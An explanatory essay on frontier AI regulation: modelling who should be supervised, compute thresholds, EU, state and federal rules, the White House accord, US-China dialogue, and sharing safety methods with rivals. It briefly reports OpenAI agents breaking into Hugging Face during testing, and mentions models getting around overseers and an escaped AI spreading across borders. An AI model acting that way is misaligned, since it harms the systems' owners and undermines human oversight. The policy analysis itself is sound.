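A regulator who thinks only the leader's care matters still has to decide whom to regulate. Laws take months or years to pass, and the top-ranked model has typically changed every seven weeks or so, so the regulator can't know in advance who will be in front. If developer $i$ has probability $p_i$ of leading when the danger is greatest, expected global safety is

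$$p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_n s_n.$$

Suppose four developers have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Each has a care level of 0.5, and supervision would raise a developer's level by 0.2. The table shows how much supervision would add to global safety on each view, with equal weights for shared risk.

| Developers supervised | Only the leader counts | All count equally | Only the least careful counts |
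|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The top three | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 |
| All four | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Even if only the leader matters, supervising just the developer most likely to lead achieves less than half of what is possible, while supervising the top three achieves 90% of it. A regulator who thinks only the leader matters should therefore cover every developer with a real chance of leading, but can ignore the rest. The rules must also apply before release, because the frontier includes unreleased models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The regulator should want the leader to be careful even if it is a foreign rival, because Americans' safety would depend on a Chinese laboratory if it took the lead.

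If every developer near the front adds risk, the regulator needs to cover much the same companies but should also limit their speed, as Gan's common rule does. The weakest-link view calls for much wider coverage. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, says the weakest-link view suggests a need for basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI.

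The choice of view also affects where to set thresholds. Governments often learn what a model can do only after it is trained, so they use the number of calculations in training as a proxy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a standard threshold of $10^{26}$ operations that would rise over time, so that it always covers only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold makes sense if only the leader matters, but if danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. For example, if the computing needed for a given capability shrinks to a third each year, a system that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ in three years.

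### What the laws cover

The table lists the main measures in place or under discussion in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, normally above $10^{25}$ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
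| California | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
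| Illinois | Frontier developers | Safety audits | Binding |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with duties that depend on size | Risk management, independent audits, incident reports | Bill before Congress |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |
| Amodei's evaluator proposal | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI to match it | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Voluntary |
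| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange of testing practices, a channel for reporting incidents | No binding terms |

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the binding laws because it applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that took the lead would have to comply or give up that market. The Act's rules for the most capable models apply even when a model's parameters are released openly. But the duties depend on putting a model on the market, so a company that kept its best system entirely for its own use could largely avoid them.

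California's law requires the largest developers to explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments. These rules are close to what a regulator focused on the leader would want. However, the companies assess themselves, and the maximum fine for a violation is lower than every outside estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

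Audits could make self-assessment more reliable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois requires audits and that California has passed new laws on approving AI auditors. An approved auditor would be particularly useful for unreleased models, because no outside researcher or customer can test them.

State law matters more here than it usually would for a global problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so if the leading developer's caution determines global risk, one state legislature can affect everybody's safety. A federal law that overrode California's rules could also do a lot of harm or good, depending on what replaced them.

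Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026 and which would set national rules on risk management, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said that it focuses only on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November another sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text of the revised version has not appeared.

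The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety rules for frontier AI, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. The White House has opposed even modest state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that used the same size thresholds as California's law and died in the state senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may still move faster than Congress.

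### What the companies have promised

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their public release. Examining a model just before release is too late to prevent accidents like OpenAI's, which happened during testing and training.

Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and to prevent them from hacking or getting into other systems unexpectedly. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent board committee would review both sets of reports.

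On paper, the accord does well on the first two of the leader-focused tests. It covers unreleased models, and every company that ranked first or a close second in late 2026 signed it. Enforcing it is the difficulty. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

The accord became slightly more concrete at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors could therefore start up to a month before there are any standards to audit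 against. That delay is small, and a bigger concern is that the companies write the standards themselves and can make them as easy to meet as they like.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published about two weeks before the accord, proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

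Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, since that is a form of care, but it could not coordinate the pace of development alone, because restraint depends on rivals. Embedded evaluators could also make restraint easier later by confirming to each company that its rivals had slowed down.

American antitrust law may hinder coordination among AI companies. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and that the accord's plan for regular meetings on standards might raise similar concerns. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid this problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to go further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes her calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban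 on superintelligence.

### The United States and China

None of the American measures would do much if the leading developer were Chinese. The main attempt to address that possibility is the dialogue between the two governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two sides would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, keep humans in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, the two sides also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

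Exchanging testing practices could make either country's developers more careful, whoever leads. An incident channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, although an early warning could help if an escaped AI system was spreading across borders.

Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their summit that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The two countries had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both agreements concern military uses of AI, so neither affects how carefully a laboratory trains its next model.

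American policy still does more to keep China from leading than to make China careful if it does lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. But a lead helps against such attacks only if someone uses it to improve the targets' security.

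Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A binding agreement looked unlikely because Trump had said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

A country can also make a leading foreign developer more careful by sharing safety methods with it, but this may help the rival get ahead. Suppose the home country's best developer has a care level of 0.7, the rival's is 0.5, and the rival has a 20% chance of leading. Expected safety is then 0.66. If a shared method raises the rival's care level to 0.6, the world becomes safer unless the method pushes the rival's chance of leading above 40%.

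Sharing the method is riskier with a less careful rival. If it raises the rival's care from 0.2 to 0.3, the break-even chance is only 25%. These calculations leave out how much the home country would mind losing, and how a smaller lead might pressure it to relax its own precautions.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers of joint safety research, which might advance the whole frontier of AI capabilities, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. Training models on human feedback is an example of the first, because this safety technique also made models perform better.

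Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification is one of the safer areas for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing went into a training run. Developing ways to do this probably doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. But inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security, and a country that helped design the verification system could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

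Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard way to report one, are also fairly safe. They mostly record what all sides already know, although a country may try to shape the standards to suit its own companies. Sharing computing facilities is harder because people can use the same machines to build dangerous systems. Joint testing for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers is also harder, since a good test may require knowledge that no government wants to give a rival.

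In the planned exchange between Washington and Beijing, both sides could probably share their protocols for testing models before release safely. Handing over the test questions for biological weapons would be much more sensitive. The two governments can therefore start without much trust, but they would be sharing the less revealing part of their work.

Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that a developer can separate from making AI more capable, including monitoring tools, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. They think research on alignment, and on supervising systems too complex for people to check directly, is much harder to separate. If keeping a superintelligence under control depends on that research, the most valuable safety work is also the hardest to share.

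The Cold War offers an easier precedent for sharing safety methods with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early permissive action links, the American devices against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, were simple enough to describe to the Soviet Union without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An equally simple method for controlling advanced AI would be an obvious one to share, but nobody knows whether one exists.

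### The case against concentrating on a few

A policy that focuses on a few companies and two states leaves most of the world with little influence over a danger it shares. Blomquist and colleagues note that most of the risk may come from a handful of countries while the consequences affect everyone. Developing countries also worry that safety rules will delay their access to AI and its economic benefits, much as they feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries.

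They warn that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have most of the power to make development safe. They propose broad cooperation that keeps the duties of those developers and states clear. The United Nations climate convention has a similar principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the problem but don't all have the same obligations.

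This is compatible with the leader-determined rule, because a country can have a say in the rules without having a laboratory that needs them. It may also have some bargaining power. The EU can set conditions for selling to its customers even though no European company leads the main rankings. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies worldwide. The Netherlands and Taiwan each host such a company, so they could influence the race without having a competitor in it. Most countries have neither a market that large nor an essential supplier, so a formal voice in international rules matters much more to them.

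Another objection is that rules aimed at the biggest companies will protect them from competition. Blomquist and colleagues don't develop this point, but recent events give it some support. In August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rulebook would stay private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Small companies would struggle to prepare for rules they can't read. Similarly, the accord lets six large companies develop standards that others may later have to follow.

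Size thresholds answer much of this objection, since small companies below them are exempt. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, so it shouldn't stop a serious competitor. In most of the race models, having fewer competitors is also safer. The weakness of the accord is that the companies may write standards that are too easy for themselves. Publishing the standards and giving the auditors legal duties would help with that, and would also help smaller companies.

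The rules may not cover the next leading developer. California and New York put most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a frontier model and stay below that threshold. California would still require it to report serious incidents, because some duties apply to every developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. State laws aren't designed to cover secret government projects.

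Rules can also stay fixed while the industry changes. One proposal in Congress would freeze state AI laws for three years, a period that Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the failed Utah bill, called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the pace of the past two years, the top-ranked model would change more than 20 times in that period.

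Belfield's proposal would require companies to notify the government before they start a frontier training run, and perhaps eventually to get permission. That would reveal a new contender months before it had a finished model, whatever its revenue. An auditor could look for undeclared runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for a secret run. The auditor would not learn what the chips were computing.

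These rules and agreements all rely on frontier AI needing huge, visible data centres. On that assumption, Belfield thinks international rules can focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. He concedes that the case for this would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. A regulator watching the biggest data centres could then miss a new leader.
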